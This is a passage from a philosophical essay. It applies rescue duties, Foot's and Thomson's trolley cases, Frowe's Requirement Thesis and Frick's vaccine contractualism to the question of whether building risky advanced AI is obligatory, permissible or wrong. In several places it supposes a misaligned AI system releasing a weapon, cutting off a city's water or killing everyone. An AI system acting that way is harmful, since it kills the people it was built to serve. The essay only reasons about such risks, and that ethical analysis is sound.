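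While companies and governments were still arguing over prices, the business ethicist Dunfee (2006), in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes*, argued that the drug companies had a duty to help, because a firm with a unique ability to rescue the victims of a catastrophe must devote substantial resources to its best efforts to aid them. He proposed that the firm spend at least the largest of four sums: what it spent on social projects in the latest year, its own five-year trend, the average for its industry and the national average. A firm in financial trouble could spend less, and one already supporting an equally good cause could continue with that instead.

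This formula sets a definite amount, but it bases that amount on companies' past giving rather than on how many people are dying. An industry that had always given little would have to spend little on an epidemic. Dunfee's principle might still require some research, since a firm could spend its $60 million looking for a better drug. But the principle applies only to firms that already have the rare ability, so a shoe manufacturer with no chemists does nothing wrong by not hiring any. An AI company that had learned to find new drugs would be more like the pharmaceutical firms, but it would still have no duty to develop a system far more powerful than it needed to find them.

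Chang (2006), in *Who's in the Business of Saving Lives?*, thinks it is arbitrary to single out drug companies. McDonald's makes a life-saving product when there is a famine, and any profitable company can save lives with money. If a firm must save people because it easily can, so must Nike and Coca-Cola. Chang does not deny that there is a duty to save lives in poor countries, only that drug companies have a special one. This objection works against a duty based on what a firm happens to produce, but less well against Dunfee's appeal to unique ability. If only one firm can make the only effective drug in an epidemic, Nike's money cannot buy that drug elsewhere. But few firms are unique in this way, and an AI company with three close rivals is not.

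Bernard Lemoine, who headed the French drug industry's association, made much the same complaint as Chang: "Nobody asks Renault to give cars to people who haven't got one." Schroeder (2011), in *Does the Pharmaceutical Sector Have a Coresponsibility for the Human Right*, quotes him and agrees that people cannot be demanding more of drug companies because only those companies are able to help. In 2008 the newer antiretrovirals that patients need when the usual ones fail cost $1,105 per patient per year in low-income countries. Hardly anybody insisted that Unilever feed the hungry, though feeding a child to prevent starvation or severe malnutrition cost between $630 and $1,260.

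Schroeder thinks patents make the difference. Drug companies sell something people need to survive, and the law lets them stop others from selling copies. Until 2005 India granted patents on processes for making drugs but not on the drugs themselves, so Indian firms could make cheap copies and sell them throughout the poor world. A trade agreement India had joined in 1994 then forced it to change its law. Some poor patients who could have bought a copy no longer could, and may have died as a result. Anything the companies must do for these patients therefore looks more like making up for a harm than like charity. Schroeder is careful about the scale of the problem, and cites a study of 65 low- and middle-income countries that found patents in force for only 1.4% of essential medicines.

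She also distinguishes accessibility from availability. A drug is inaccessible if it exists but the poor cannot pay for it, and unavailable if nobody has developed it, as often happens with diseases that mainly affect the poor. The patent argument covers only accessibility, because nobody can hold a patent on a drug that does not exist. The two aims can conflict, because companies that had to surrender their rights whenever a drug saved lives would have a reason to work on something else. An essay from the Prindle Institute gives the example of a firm choosing between a life-saving medicine, which others could copy in an emergency, and a new kind of Viagra, which they could not. Strict rules about sharing AI's benefits might similarly discourage medical research, unless governments paid for the work or rewarded it in some other way.

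Rescue may also not be the right idea for any of this. A Jotwell review of work by the legal scholar Rebecca Wolitz lists what a duty of rescue usually requires: someone to rescue, someone able to do it, an emergency, a significant benefit and minimal burden on the rescuer. High drug prices that last for decades are not obviously an emergency. Wolitz (2019), in *A Corporate Duty to Rescue*, adds that the duty falls on whoever can help now, regardless of who caused the trouble. If a company has wrongly kept prices high, calling it a rescuer hides its guilt. It would be similarly suspect to call an AI firm a rescuer for offering cures to workers it had made unemployed.

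### Is medical research a kind of rescue?

Dunfee and his critics argued mostly about existing drugs. In *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, Harris (2005) asked whether people must help to find new ones. He wrote at a time of deep suspicion about medical research, which had a history of abuses. In the Tuskegee study, for example, American researchers left 412 poor black men with untreated syphilis between 1932 and 1972, even after penicillin was known to work. Rules written in response to such abuses protect research subjects, but Harris thought they had also encouraged the idea that volunteering for research is generous, probably reckless and never obligatory.

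His first argument appeals to the duty of rescue, and he later defended it with Chan. His second appeals to fairness: nearly everyone has benefited from vaccines, antibiotics and other results of past research, so refusing to do anything to support research is free riding. Harris limited both arguments to well-designed research with a reasonable prospect of producing important, beneficial knowledge, and allowed that someone might have a good excuse in a particular case.

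He compared taking part in research to jury service. British citizens between 18 and 70 can be required to spend ten days or more on a jury, although most are never called. The comparison works well for giving a blood sample, a small burden that many people can share. It is a poor comparison for building AI, which could take a decade of someone's life and, more seriously, exposes strangers to a risk of death, as jury service does not. The argument from fairness has a similar limit. Someone who has benefited from penicillin may owe medicine a contribution, but she could make it by joining a vaccine trial.

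Brassington replied in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research* that neither fairness nor rescue establishes the duty, though he left open whether other grounds might. Others thought Harris had shown only that research is one good cause among many. A later paper, *Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty*, bases the duty on an imaginary agreement instead. Nobody knows what medical care they will need, and good care depends on continuing research, so everyone has reason to agree to take part. This approach is promising for ordinary drug trials, but people making such an agreement about advanced AI would also want to know how likely it was to kill them.

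Brassington's objection to the rescue argument was partly about time. If bystanders could save him from pain either now or later, he would want them to do it now, since future pain may never come. Chan and Harris answered with the case of a child who is likely to drown in your swimming pool tomorrow unless you put up a fence today. You plainly have to put up the fence. It also doesn't matter whether the victims exist yet. Someone who puts a slow poison in a reservoir wrongs the people it kills 200 years later, even though none of them has been born yet. Chan and Harris infer that we have as much reason to benefit future people as present ones. The poisoning case does not quite show that, because it concerns a duty not to kill, which may be stricter than the duty to help. But the fence case does show that a duty of rescue can require action before an emergency begins.

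Chan and Harris hold that a duty to prevent harm is fulfilled only when somebody prevents it, not by trying. This is sensible on the beach, where the swimmer needs someone to reach him and it doesn't matter who. But it has a strange consequence for research, because most attempts to find a new drug fail. A chemist who worked carefully for twenty years on a compound that turned out to be useless would have left the duty unfulfilled, and so would all her colleagues. It seems better to say that she did her duty. Chan and Harris admit that they cannot say how much research is enough. This matters especially to companies. In a discussion reported by Knowledge at Wharton, one speaker recommended rescue as a business principle because it has a "built-in limit to the amount of assistance required".

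### Known victims and unknown ones

When a little girl falls into a well or a mine collapses in Chile, millions of people watch the rescue and hardly anyone asks what it costs. Parsi (2015), in *Rethinking the Rescue Paradigm*, uses both examples to ask why we value identified lives more than statistical ones. A statistical life is the life of someone whose death we can predict without knowing who they are, such as one of the children who will fall into uncovered wells next year. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen named the urge to save identified people the "rule of rescue" in 1986, as Verweij (2015) recounts in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*. *The rule of rescue* (2003) describes how the rule conflicts with cost-effectiveness analysis, which aims to get as much health as possible from a health service's budget.

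Most of the people whom advanced AI might save are statistical lives, so if these count for less than identifiable ones, the argument from rescue is weaker. Suppose a mining company can spend £10 million either on digging out one trapped man or on roof supports that would prevent ten deaths among its 20,000 miners over the next decade. One defence of saving the trapped man comes from contractualism, the theory that we must be able to justify our principles to each person separately. He will certainly die if he isn't dug out, whereas each of the others faces an extra risk of only one in 2,000 without the supports, so none of them has as strong a complaint as he does.

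But ten of those miners will die, and each will lose what the trapped man would have lost. The company escapes their complaints only because nobody knows yet who they are. Verweij argues in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* that contractualism cannot justify the rule. He finds solidarity more promising, though of limited use in deciding how to spend health budgets. A mining town that left a man underground while he tapped on the pipes would lose something important. That could justify spending extra on him, but surely not letting any number of unknown people die. It is therefore a weak objection to medical research that we can't name the people it would save.

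Not knowing how to save people is a more serious obstacle than not knowing whom we would save. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. Nobody knows how to cure a man with motor neurone disease, even if we know exactly who he is. Pool fences work, though we can't tell which children they will save. If rescue required a known means, research into a cure would not count as rescue, even when we know who needs it.

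That requirement seems too strict. When a walker goes missing in the mountains, the volunteers searching for her do not know where she is or whether she is alive, and we still call it a rescue. They must go out if there is a fair chance of finding her, and they may stop when there is none. Research on a disease whose mechanism scientists largely understand is similar, and Harris's "reasonable prospect" is a sensible test for it. Building superintelligence in the hope that it will cure everything is more like searching a mountain range that no one has mapped. AI-designed drugs are some evidence of what less powerful systems can do.

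Chan and Harris would point out that a small chance of saving very many people can be worth more than a near-certainty of saving one. A project with one chance in 1,000 of saving 100,000 people saves 100 on average. This reasoning is sound when we have some basis for the figures. But someone might claim that a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people alive, which averages 8,000 lives. If the true chance is one in a hundred billion, the average is less than a tenth of a life, and no one can tell which chance is right for a machine that does not exist. Anyone who relies on tiny chances of enormous benefits must also count similar chances of disaster, which might cancel them out.

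So the duty of rescue can extend to research, as a duty to support promising work of some kind. It weakens as the work becomes more speculative, and it would seldom require a particular person to make a particular thing.

### "A form of murder"

Andreessen's charge of murder goes much further. The words Fortune quotes are about an AI "prevented from existing", so the charge is against people who stop others from building AI. The quoted words do not mention people who simply fail to build it, though a defender of the argument from rescue might want to accuse them too.

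It is easy to confuse killing, withholding a remedy, preventing a rescue and failing to invent a remedy. In a pair of cases from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, Alfred wants his wife dead and kills her by putting cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert also wants his wife dead, but she puts the fluid in her own coffee, mistaking it for cream, and he lets her die by withholding the antidote he has. Some people conclude from such cases that killing is no worse than letting die, since Bert seems as wicked as Alfred. Suppose instead that Bert has no antidote, but a neighbour comes running with one and Bert locks the door. He has then prevented a rescue. Finally, suppose that the wife of Carl, a clerk, dies of the same poison in a world where nobody has invented an antidote. Carl might have become a chemist and found one, but it would be absurd to call him a murderer because he didn't.

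Andreessen's best support comes from Rachels's *Killing and Starving to Death*, which defends the Equivalence Thesis, that letting people die is as bad as killing them. Rachels knew that most people disagree, and suggested that their intuitions might reflect only prejudice or selfishness. The encyclopedia entry *Killing and letting die* (2001) describes the ordinary view, in which people who give nothing to famine relief may feel somewhat guilty but do not consider themselves murderers. Even if Rachels is right, the thesis applies to Bert, who has an antidote, but not to Carl. Letting someone die requires being able to save them, and Carl could at best have started on something that might have saved his wife years later. The Chamberlens are the nearest historical match to Bert, though they wanted customers rather than anyone's death. An engineer who declines to work on AI is much closer to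 Carl.

Andreessen was really writing about the locked door. Preventing a rescue is worse than failing to help, and in a clear case it can be as bad as killing. But the neighbour's antidote works, and carrying it into the house endangers nobody. If he were bringing it by driving a lorry through a crowded playground, stopping him would not be murder, even if Bert's wife died. A commentary in Fortune (2023), published the day after Andreessen's piece, raised the question of the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". Anyone who restricts AI because of that danger is like someone trying to stop the lorry. If they are wrong about the danger, people may die because of their mistake, which is serious but still not murder.

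Patents make it hard to accept Andreessen's principle even on his own terms. A company that uses a patent to stop an Indian firm from copying its AIDS drug keeps a remedy from people who need it. The drug is known to work and the patients are already ill, so the case is far clearer than that of an AI nobody has built. Defenders of patents reply that the system saves more lives in the long run because it encourages companies to invent. They may well be right, but then avoiding a greater harm sometimes justifies keeping a remedy from people, and those who want to slow AI down can give the same kind of defence.

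## The rescue jeep and the runaway trolley: saving some by killing another

Five patients in a hospital will die unless the staff make a certain gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who can't be moved. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, thought it would be wrong to make the gas, even though one death would prevent five. But she thought that if five patients each needed a fifth of the supply of a scarce drug and a sixth patient needed all of it, the staff should treat the five and let the sixth die. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the number of deaths can't be what makes one choice right and the other wrong.

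Foot was examining the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral thought that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but may not cause the same harm intentionally. The doctrine does not explain the difference between the gas and the drug, because in both cases the hospital does not want the sixth patient to die and his death is of no use to it. People who hope to build advanced AI don't want to kill anyone either, so the gas is a much fairer comparison for their work than an ordinary murder.

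### Why the hospital may not make the gas

Foot answered that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. In the scarce drug case, the hospital owes help to six patients but cannot help them all, so it should help as many as it can. In the gas case, it would injure one patient to help the others. This difference remains even when the duty to help is very strict, since a father may not commit murder to feed his starving children. Foot did not claim that killing one person is wrong however many others it would save. Some number of lives might be large enough, though she did not suggest one.

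In her own essay, *Killing and letting die*, Foot gave a similar pair of cases about a jeep whose passengers are hurrying to save five people from a rising tide. In the first, they hear of a man in danger somewhere else and have to leave him to die, because they would lose the five if they went to help him. In the second, a man is stuck on the narrow road ahead. He will be safe if the jeep stops, but the passengers can reach the five in time only by driving over him. Foot thought they may leave the first man but may not drive over the second.

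She explained this by asking who starts the events that lead to each death. The passengers did nothing to put the first man in danger, but they would start the events that killed the second. A person's right not to be interfered with protects him against this, and that right is usually harder to override than a right to help.

Warren Quinn drew the line slightly differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he held that people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, either their own or that of an object such as a vehicle. They merely allow harm when that contribution is a failure to prevent it. Quinn imagined a passenger on a train that is taking him to rescue some drowning people. The passenger sees a man tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but lets it run on because he wants to arrive. Quinn thought this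 passenger kills the man, although he does nothing, because the train is acting on his behalf.

Quinn also tried to show why a right against being killed should be stronger than a right to be saved. He argued that if rescuers were allowed to drive over the trapped man whenever others stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over what happened to his body. It would in effect belong to everyone, to be used wherever it did the most good. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this does not explain why rights against harm in particular should take priority, since we could equally give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard answers that nothing properly belongs to us unless others are forbidden to impose on it, and that doing harm is a way of imposing.

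Quinn's argument is convincing, but it does not establish how strong the protection must be. A man could have a real say over his body even if saving a million lives would justify overriding it, as long as saving five would not.

### Sending the danger somewhere else

Foot's 1967 essay also contains the case now known as the trolley problem. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thought the driver should steer towards the one. He will kill somebody whatever he does, so his duty not to injure the five conflicts with his duty not to injure the one, and he should do the smaller injury.

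In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a bystander. The driver has fainted, and the bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley towards the one man. If he walks away, he will kill nobody, so on Foot's reasoning he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he may throw it, which implies that killing one person is not always worse than letting five die.

But Thomson also thought that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man and use his organs to save five patients. One difference is that the surgeon needs the young man's organs to save anyone, whereas the bystander could save the five even if the side track were empty. Thomson doubted that this difference fully explains why the surgeon may not kill and the bystander may. Suppose the side track loops back to the five, and only the workman's body would stop the trolley before it reached them. The bystander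 now needs the workman too, but Thomson thought he may still throw the switch. The difference also doesn't explain why making the gas in the hospital seems wrong, because the gas would save the five patients even if the sixth room were empty.

Foot's later essay offers a simpler idea, that the bystander diverts an existing danger while the hospital would start a new one. She thought we may divert a flood to where it will drown fewer people, but may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, supports this with an example in which the driver can stop the trolley only by setting off a bomb, and a piece of the bomb will kill someone standing nearby. Kamm thinks setting off the bomb is wrong, even though the death is an unwanted side effect and the driver would otherwise kill five people himself.

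Even diverting an existing danger takes more justification than leaving it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Kamm's cases, in which a bystander can divert a trolley from five people onto a track with five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, it would not matter whether he threw the switch, but he clearly must not. So he may divert the trolley only if he saves more people than he kills, though we can't determine from this case how many more.

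In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. She imagined that he could also turn the trolley onto himself. If he wants to do a good deed and can make the necessary sacrifice himself, she argued, he may not impose it on a stranger. He doesn't have to sacrifice his own life either, so he may turn the trolley onto himself or let the five die, but he may not kill the workman. She thought he also may not kill the workman when he has no way to turn the trolley onto himself, since most of us would not choose to die even if we could. In a passage quoted by the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, she compared the bystander to someone who steals money to send to Oxfam because he doesn't feel like sending his own.

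William FitzPatrick replied that theft is wrong except in exceptional cases, and that the runaway trolley is exceptional. Morality cannot require the bystander to die, but he still has a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths. This seems right, because a man's refusal to die for five strangers does not show that saving them cannot justify killing one other person. Still, Thomson was right to be suspicious of people who do good by imposing the harm on someone else. A company that risked a disaster in one poor country while its own staff lived safely elsewhere would deserve that suspicion, but if its system killed everyone, the staff would die too.

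The philosopher Howard Nye doubts that any plausible principle allows us to turn the trolley but forbids us to drive over the man on the road. If he is right, we have to give up one of the two judgements. We could allow driving over the man, which seems about as bad as cutting up the surgeon's patient, or we could agree with Thomson that the bystander must leave the switch alone. Agreeing with Thomson would make step 5 of the argument for building AI harder to defend, because a developer could no longer appeal even to the bystander's permission to turn the trolley.

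### If you may turn the trolley, must you?

If Thomson's first view was correct, the bystander may turn the trolley, but it does not follow that he must. She noticed in 1985 that everyone she asked about Foot's driver thought he may turn it, but only some thought he had to.

The bystander's permission is a lesser-evil justification. He infringes the workman's right not to be killed, but this is justified because he prevents much greater harm to others. A less deadly example, which Foot took from Elizabeth Anscombe, is destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. The owner did nothing to lose his right to the house. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, point out that people who act on this basis still owe their victims something, perhaps an apology or compensation. They also think we are very often free not to act on such a justification.

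Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, disagrees. Her Requirement Thesis holds that people who have a lesser-evil justification for harming someone for the sake of others must ordinarily act on it. She regards these cases as rescues. Ordinarily we must rescue people unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from us or violate someone else's rights. If neither exception applies, Frowe thinks we must carry out the rescue even when it harms innocent people. Her argument about the bystander has three premises.

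1. A person must minimise harm to others when she can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
2. By turning the trolley, the bystander would minimise harm without violating anyone's rights.
3. He can turn it without bearing an unreasonable cost.

The bystander must therefore turn the trolley. In the second premise, "violating" a right means infringing it without justification. The bystander infringes the workman's right but does not violate it if he has a lesser-evil justification. Anyone who accepts Thomson's later view will reject this premise, but someone who already agrees that the bystander may turn the trolley can hardly reject it.

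Alec Walen and David Wasserman reject the third premise because they think turning the trolley makes the bystander a killer, and nobody can force him to become one. This objection is weak. Killing a man would probably haunt the bystander, but it is hard to believe that his distress matters more than the four extra deaths if he did nothing. If the lone workman were his son, he would lose far more, and Frowe's exception for unreasonable sacrifices would apply.

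That leaves the first premise, which some philosophers would reject even when a rescue harms nobody. In a reply printed with Foot's 1967 essay, Anscombe argued much like the sceptic about Pummer's lifebuoy. She thought that someone who takes a boat to one stranded person instead of several does not act badly unless he acts out of contempt for the others. If she is right, Frowe's argument fails even before the trolley case is considered, but Pummer's answer to the sceptic also applies to her view.

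### When the reasons roughly balance

In *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) accept the second and third premises but object to the first. Frowe admits that the reasons to prevent harm and the reasons to respect a right can be exactly equal. When they are, the bystander may do either, so the first premise is false as it stands. It needs only a small correction: we must minimise harm when the reasons to do so outweigh the reasons against it and the sacrifice required of us is reasonable.

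If the reasons could only be unequal or exactly equal, this correction would change very little. Suppose five lives exactly balanced the workman's right. Saving a sixth person's leg as well would then tip the balance, and the bystander would have to turn the trolley. He would have a choice only in extremely rare cases.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think the reasons can also roughly balance. Someone who cannot decide between a career in corporate law and one in philosophy usually remains undecided if the law firm offers her slightly more money. If she had considered the two careers exactly equal, the extra money would have settled it. They think the bystander's choice is similar, because saving five lives neither outweighs the workman's right nor is outweighed by it, and the same is true of saving six.

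They suggest, as an illustration, that a bystander may not turn the trolley to save only one person, may choose whether to turn it to save between three and eighteen, and must turn it to save a hundred. Both limits rise when the right is stricter, as it is when a rescuer uses someone's body to stop the trolley. Pushing a man in front of it might be wrong if this saved fewer than 100 people, optional if it saved 100, and a duty if it saved 500. In general, if a rescuer must save at least N people before she may kill one, she has to kill only when she could save more than M times N, where M is five in one of their examples.

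This reply defeats Frowe's argument as she gives it, because she assumes without argument that reasons are either unequal or exactly equal. It shows how turning the trolley could be optional but doesn't prove that it is, and someone who thinks that an extra life must always make a difference can still side with Frowe. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept that the bystander must turn the trolley once enough lives are at stake, so the dispute is about how many lives that takes.

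Gordon-Solmon (2023), in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, develops the idea of rough balance and offers a way to reject the corrected premise. Rejecting it would leave people free to refuse in more cases. She discusses permissible moral mistakes, which are choices that are morally worse than another but still not wrong. A woman who spends Saturday reading when she could have helped her neighbour move house has perhaps made one. The idea is believable for small favours, but much harder to believe for a bystander who could save a hundred people by killing one and walks away for no particular reason.

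Another possibility is that some reasons can make an act permissible without ever making it a duty, an idea Gordon-Solmon and Pummer take from Joshua Gert. The five lives might then justify turning the trolley, even though the workman's right is the stronger reason in deciding what the bystander must do. But saving lives is often a duty, as it is at the pond, so anyone who takes this view needs to explain why the same reason no longer creates a duty when the rescue would kill someone.

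Peter Graham's reply to Frowe, *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023), appears in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection edited by Lillehammer. Graham also rejects Frowe's first premise, and he adds an argument, taken from Kamm, that the bystander may leave the trolley alone. Frowe can allow for exact ties, so if those were the only exceptions to her premise, rejecting it would do little to show that the bystander is free not to turn the trolley. Graham's second argument matters more because it would establish that freedom directly.

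In her lecture, Kamm suggests that the driver of the trolley might have a duty to turn it, because he would otherwise kill the five, while a bystander is free to choose whether to turn it. This view fits most people's reactions. It would mean that a company whose machine was about to kill people had a duty to divert it, even if a stranger in the same position did not.

### Is advanced AI a new danger?

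Disease and ageing are like the tide that threatens the five, and advanced AI would not divert those dangers onto someone else. If a misaligned system released a weapon or cut off a city's water, people would die from something its builders had started. A developer who builds AI to cure disease is therefore much more like the hospital making the gas, or Foot's rescuers starting a flood to put out a fire, than like someone diverting the trolley.

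Building AI might resemble turning the trolley if a rival would otherwise build a more dangerous system. Suppose a careless company is about to finish a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone. A careful company could finish first with a system that has a 5% chance, and the careless company would then stop. Everyone's risk would fall by 15 percentage points, so the careful company might not need a lesser-evil justification, because it would leave nobody with worse prospects. But it would be rescuing people from its rival's AI rather than from cancer, and the benefit depends on the rival carrying on if the careful company does nothing and stopping if the careful company wins. If each company builds only because it expects the other to, neither is diverting a danger that would exist without the race.

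Some deaths would be harder to classify. If a terrorist used an obedient system to design a virus, the terrorist would start the events that killed people, and the developer would have supplied the means. Foot counted removing an obstacle to harm as a way of allowing it, so she might have judged the developer less severely than the hospital. But if the developer made a weapon and handed it over, he did more than remove an obstacle. And merely allowing the deaths would be no excuse if he could easily have foreseen the attack.

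In a case similar to Quinn's train, a company discovers that a powerful medical system it is running is behaving dangerously. The engineers could shut it down but leave it on because they want the cures. Although they do nothing further, Quinn's view implies that they kill whoever dies as a result, because the system is working on their behalf.

A company might also argue that it caused the emergency and so has a special duty to end it. Perhaps someone stole one of its earlier systems and used it to start an epidemic, and the company now wants to build a far more dangerous system to find a cure. In one of Thomson's versions of the surgeon's case, the five patients need organs because the surgeon carelessly gave them the wrong drug. She thought he still may not cut up the young man, even though he will have killed the five if they die. Similarly, the company would owe its victims a great deal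 of help, but its guilt would not give it more freedom to endanger other people.

### 620 million lives against 410 million

Frowe's thesis applies only if a developer already has a lesser-evil justification for building advanced AI. If building it would be wrong because it would save too few people for each one it killed, the developer has no permission that could become a duty.

At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all those deaths but had a 5% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. Its expected death toll would be 410 million, so it would save about 1.5 people for each expected death. Whether that is enough depends on how many lives a rescuer must save for each one he takes. The table assumes that no safer means is available and that the burden on the developer is acceptable. For Gordon-Solmon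 and Pummer, it uses their example in which M is five.

| Lives a rescuer must save for each one taken | Deaths the AI must prevent | On Frowe's view | On Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's view | Highest acceptable risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 million | Must build | May build or refuse | 7.6% |
| 2 | 820 million | Must not build | Must not build | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2.05 billion | Must not build | Must not build | 1.5% |

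So the dispute about the Requirement Thesis makes a difference only in the first row. But a ratio of 1 implies that killing is no worse than letting die, and Kamm's case with five people on each track suggests that even turning a trolley requires a higher ratio. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer set the lower limit for the trolley at three. At that ratio the risk could be no higher than about 2.5%, and lower still if starting a new danger is harder to justify than diverting an old one. These ratios are only illustrations, but anyone who thinks that killing is clearly worse than letting die should conclude that 1.5 to 1 is not enough.

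The calculation also favors AI by assuming that the system starts work at once and prevents every death. If it prevented only half the deaths, or took five years to arrive, it would save about 310 million people, fewer than the 410 million we should expect it to kill. It would have to prevent about two-thirds of all deaths to save as many people as we should expect it to kill. It also could not save patients in a future where it had killed them. If we count only the 95% of cases in which everyone survives, the expected number saved falls to about 590 million, and the ratio of people saved to people killed falls to 1.4.

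The 5% is an assumption too. At 10%, which Hubinger thinks is too low, the expected deaths exceed the 620 million saved. At Irving's estimate of about 50%, the AI would kill more than six people for each one it saved. But at 0.5%, it would save about 15 people for each one it killed. That is enough for every row of the table, and Frowe would then say that the developer must build it. People who agree completely about the ethics could therefore disagree about whether there is a duty because they disagree about the risk.

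The ratio also depends heavily on the choice of ten years. Over a little more than 13 years, the AI would prevent 820 million deaths and the ratio would be 2. Over 33 years, it would be 5. A longer period raises the ratio without making the AI any safer. It also gives researchers more time to find the same cures more safely, so the AI is less likely to be necessary.

In this example, the AI kills either nobody or everybody, and 410 million deaths is only the average. Trolley cases give little guidance here, because the deaths in them are certain. Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, argues that principles drawn from such cases cannot tell us when we may do something useful that puts unidentified people at risk, which is how almost all harm outside crime happens. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reply in Lillehammer's collection that imposing a risk is itself a kind of harm, and that innocent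 people have a right against it that can be overridden. On that view, the developer would need to justify the risk to all 8.2 billion people even if the AI turned out to be harmless.

One way to deal with uncertainty is to let people act once they are sure enough that they will not kill anyone wrongly, much as a jury convicts only when it has no reasonable doubt. Lazar's *In dubious battle* rejects this approach, and the example shows one reason to do so. If being 95% sure were enough, the developer could go ahead whether the machine endangered ten people or everyone on Earth.

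Multiplying each outcome by its probability takes account of the numbers, but standard decision theory then requires people to choose whichever option comes out best. If we counted each killing as twice as bad as a death from disease, a developer would have to build AI as soon as the ratio passed 2. That would settle the dispute in Frowe's favour without any argument about trolleys. Lazar and Graham therefore think anyone who believes in a freedom to refuse needs a different rule for choosing under risk.

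The possibility of extinction also matters. The bystander can apologise to the workman's family, and a town can rebuild the house it destroyed to stop a fire. A developer whose machine killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate and no later generations. The calculation leaves out those generations, and it counts a death at 20 the same as a death at 95.

The figures leave out what the people in danger might gain from advanced AI. The man on the road had nothing to gain from the jeep driving on, since he would have been safe if it had stopped. But most of the 8.2 billion people whom advanced AI would endanger will eventually fall ill and might need its cures.

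## Mass vaccination: endangering people who also stand to gain

A nurse who vaccinates a child exposes the child to a small risk of a serious reaction but also protects the child from a disease. Hardly anyone blames the nurse, even though a health service that vaccinates millions of children will almost certainly harm a few. If the people whom advanced AI endangers also stand to gain from it, its builders may be more like the nurse than like the passengers in Foot's jeep.

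### A million children and three vaccines

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus will leave each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so we should expect about 1,000 deaths without knowing whose. Vaccine 3 is certain to save 999,000 children unharmed and to fail for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by a shared genetic peculiarity.

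Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected death toll, but Frick thinks they are morally very different. As a contractualist, he compares the strongest complaints individual children could make and does not add their complaints together. He also judges each complaint ex ante, by the child's prospects at the time we choose. A child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is then only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and weaker than a complaint against losing the use of a leg. So Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

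He argues mainly by considering one child at a time. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with numbers for a girl called Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so Vaccine 2 gives them all better prospects. If Ann then died, the doctors could honestly tell her parents that they had chosen what was best for her on the information they had.

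This argument is convincing for vaccines, but Frick's vaccines never kill anyone. The virus kills the unlucky children, whereas advanced AI might itself kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose instead that Vaccine 2 always stops the virus but causes a fatal reaction in one child in 1,000. The doctors would kill about 1,000 children, yet parents would have just as much reason to want the vaccine, since their children would all die without it. Killing seems easier to justify when the act endangers the same person it is meant to save. But if the virus threatened only one child in 10,000, the same vaccine would be ten times as dangerous as the disease, and nobody could say it was in any child's interest.

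### The children who will die

An ex post test judges a policy by how each person fares afterwards. Vaccine 1 is better on this test, because at least one child will almost certainly die if we choose Vaccine 2, and death is a far greater loss than a paralysed leg. We don't know who that child will be, but she will have died so that the others could keep the use of both legs. T. M. Scanlon, the leading contractualist, originally judged principles in this way, but he later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

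The ex post test would forbid too many ordinary activities. A new motorway, for example, will foreseeably kill somebody, and most of its users gain only a quicker journey. Frick can allow the motorway if it improves everyone's prospects. To explain why he would still forbid Vaccine 3, he distinguishes between cases in which "we know that someone will die" and cases in which "there is someone whom we know will die".

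Rüger doubts that this difference can matter so much. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one weak and 25 strong. You must choose between letting him shoot at the weak box, which will kill the person inside, and letting him shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will be permanently disfigured by splinters. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist should save her, because none of the others would lose nearly as much. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage has only one chance in 26 of being in the weak box. If death counts as 0 and disfigurement lowers a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage can expect a life worth 9.62 on average if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore implies that you should let the person in the weak box die.

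It is hard to believe that painting the boxes black makes it right to let Zeta die. A defender of the ex ante test could reply that all 26 hostages, if asked, would prefer you to choose the weak box. I would not dismiss that reply, but it shows how much can depend on ignorance, which people can sometimes remove. Frick discusses a vaccine that will certainly fail for some children whom only a very expensive test could identify. He thinks we may give it without testing, because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to learn more about each child. This defence would not help a health ministry that refused to pay for a cheap test, or an AI company that avoided finding out whom its product would kill.

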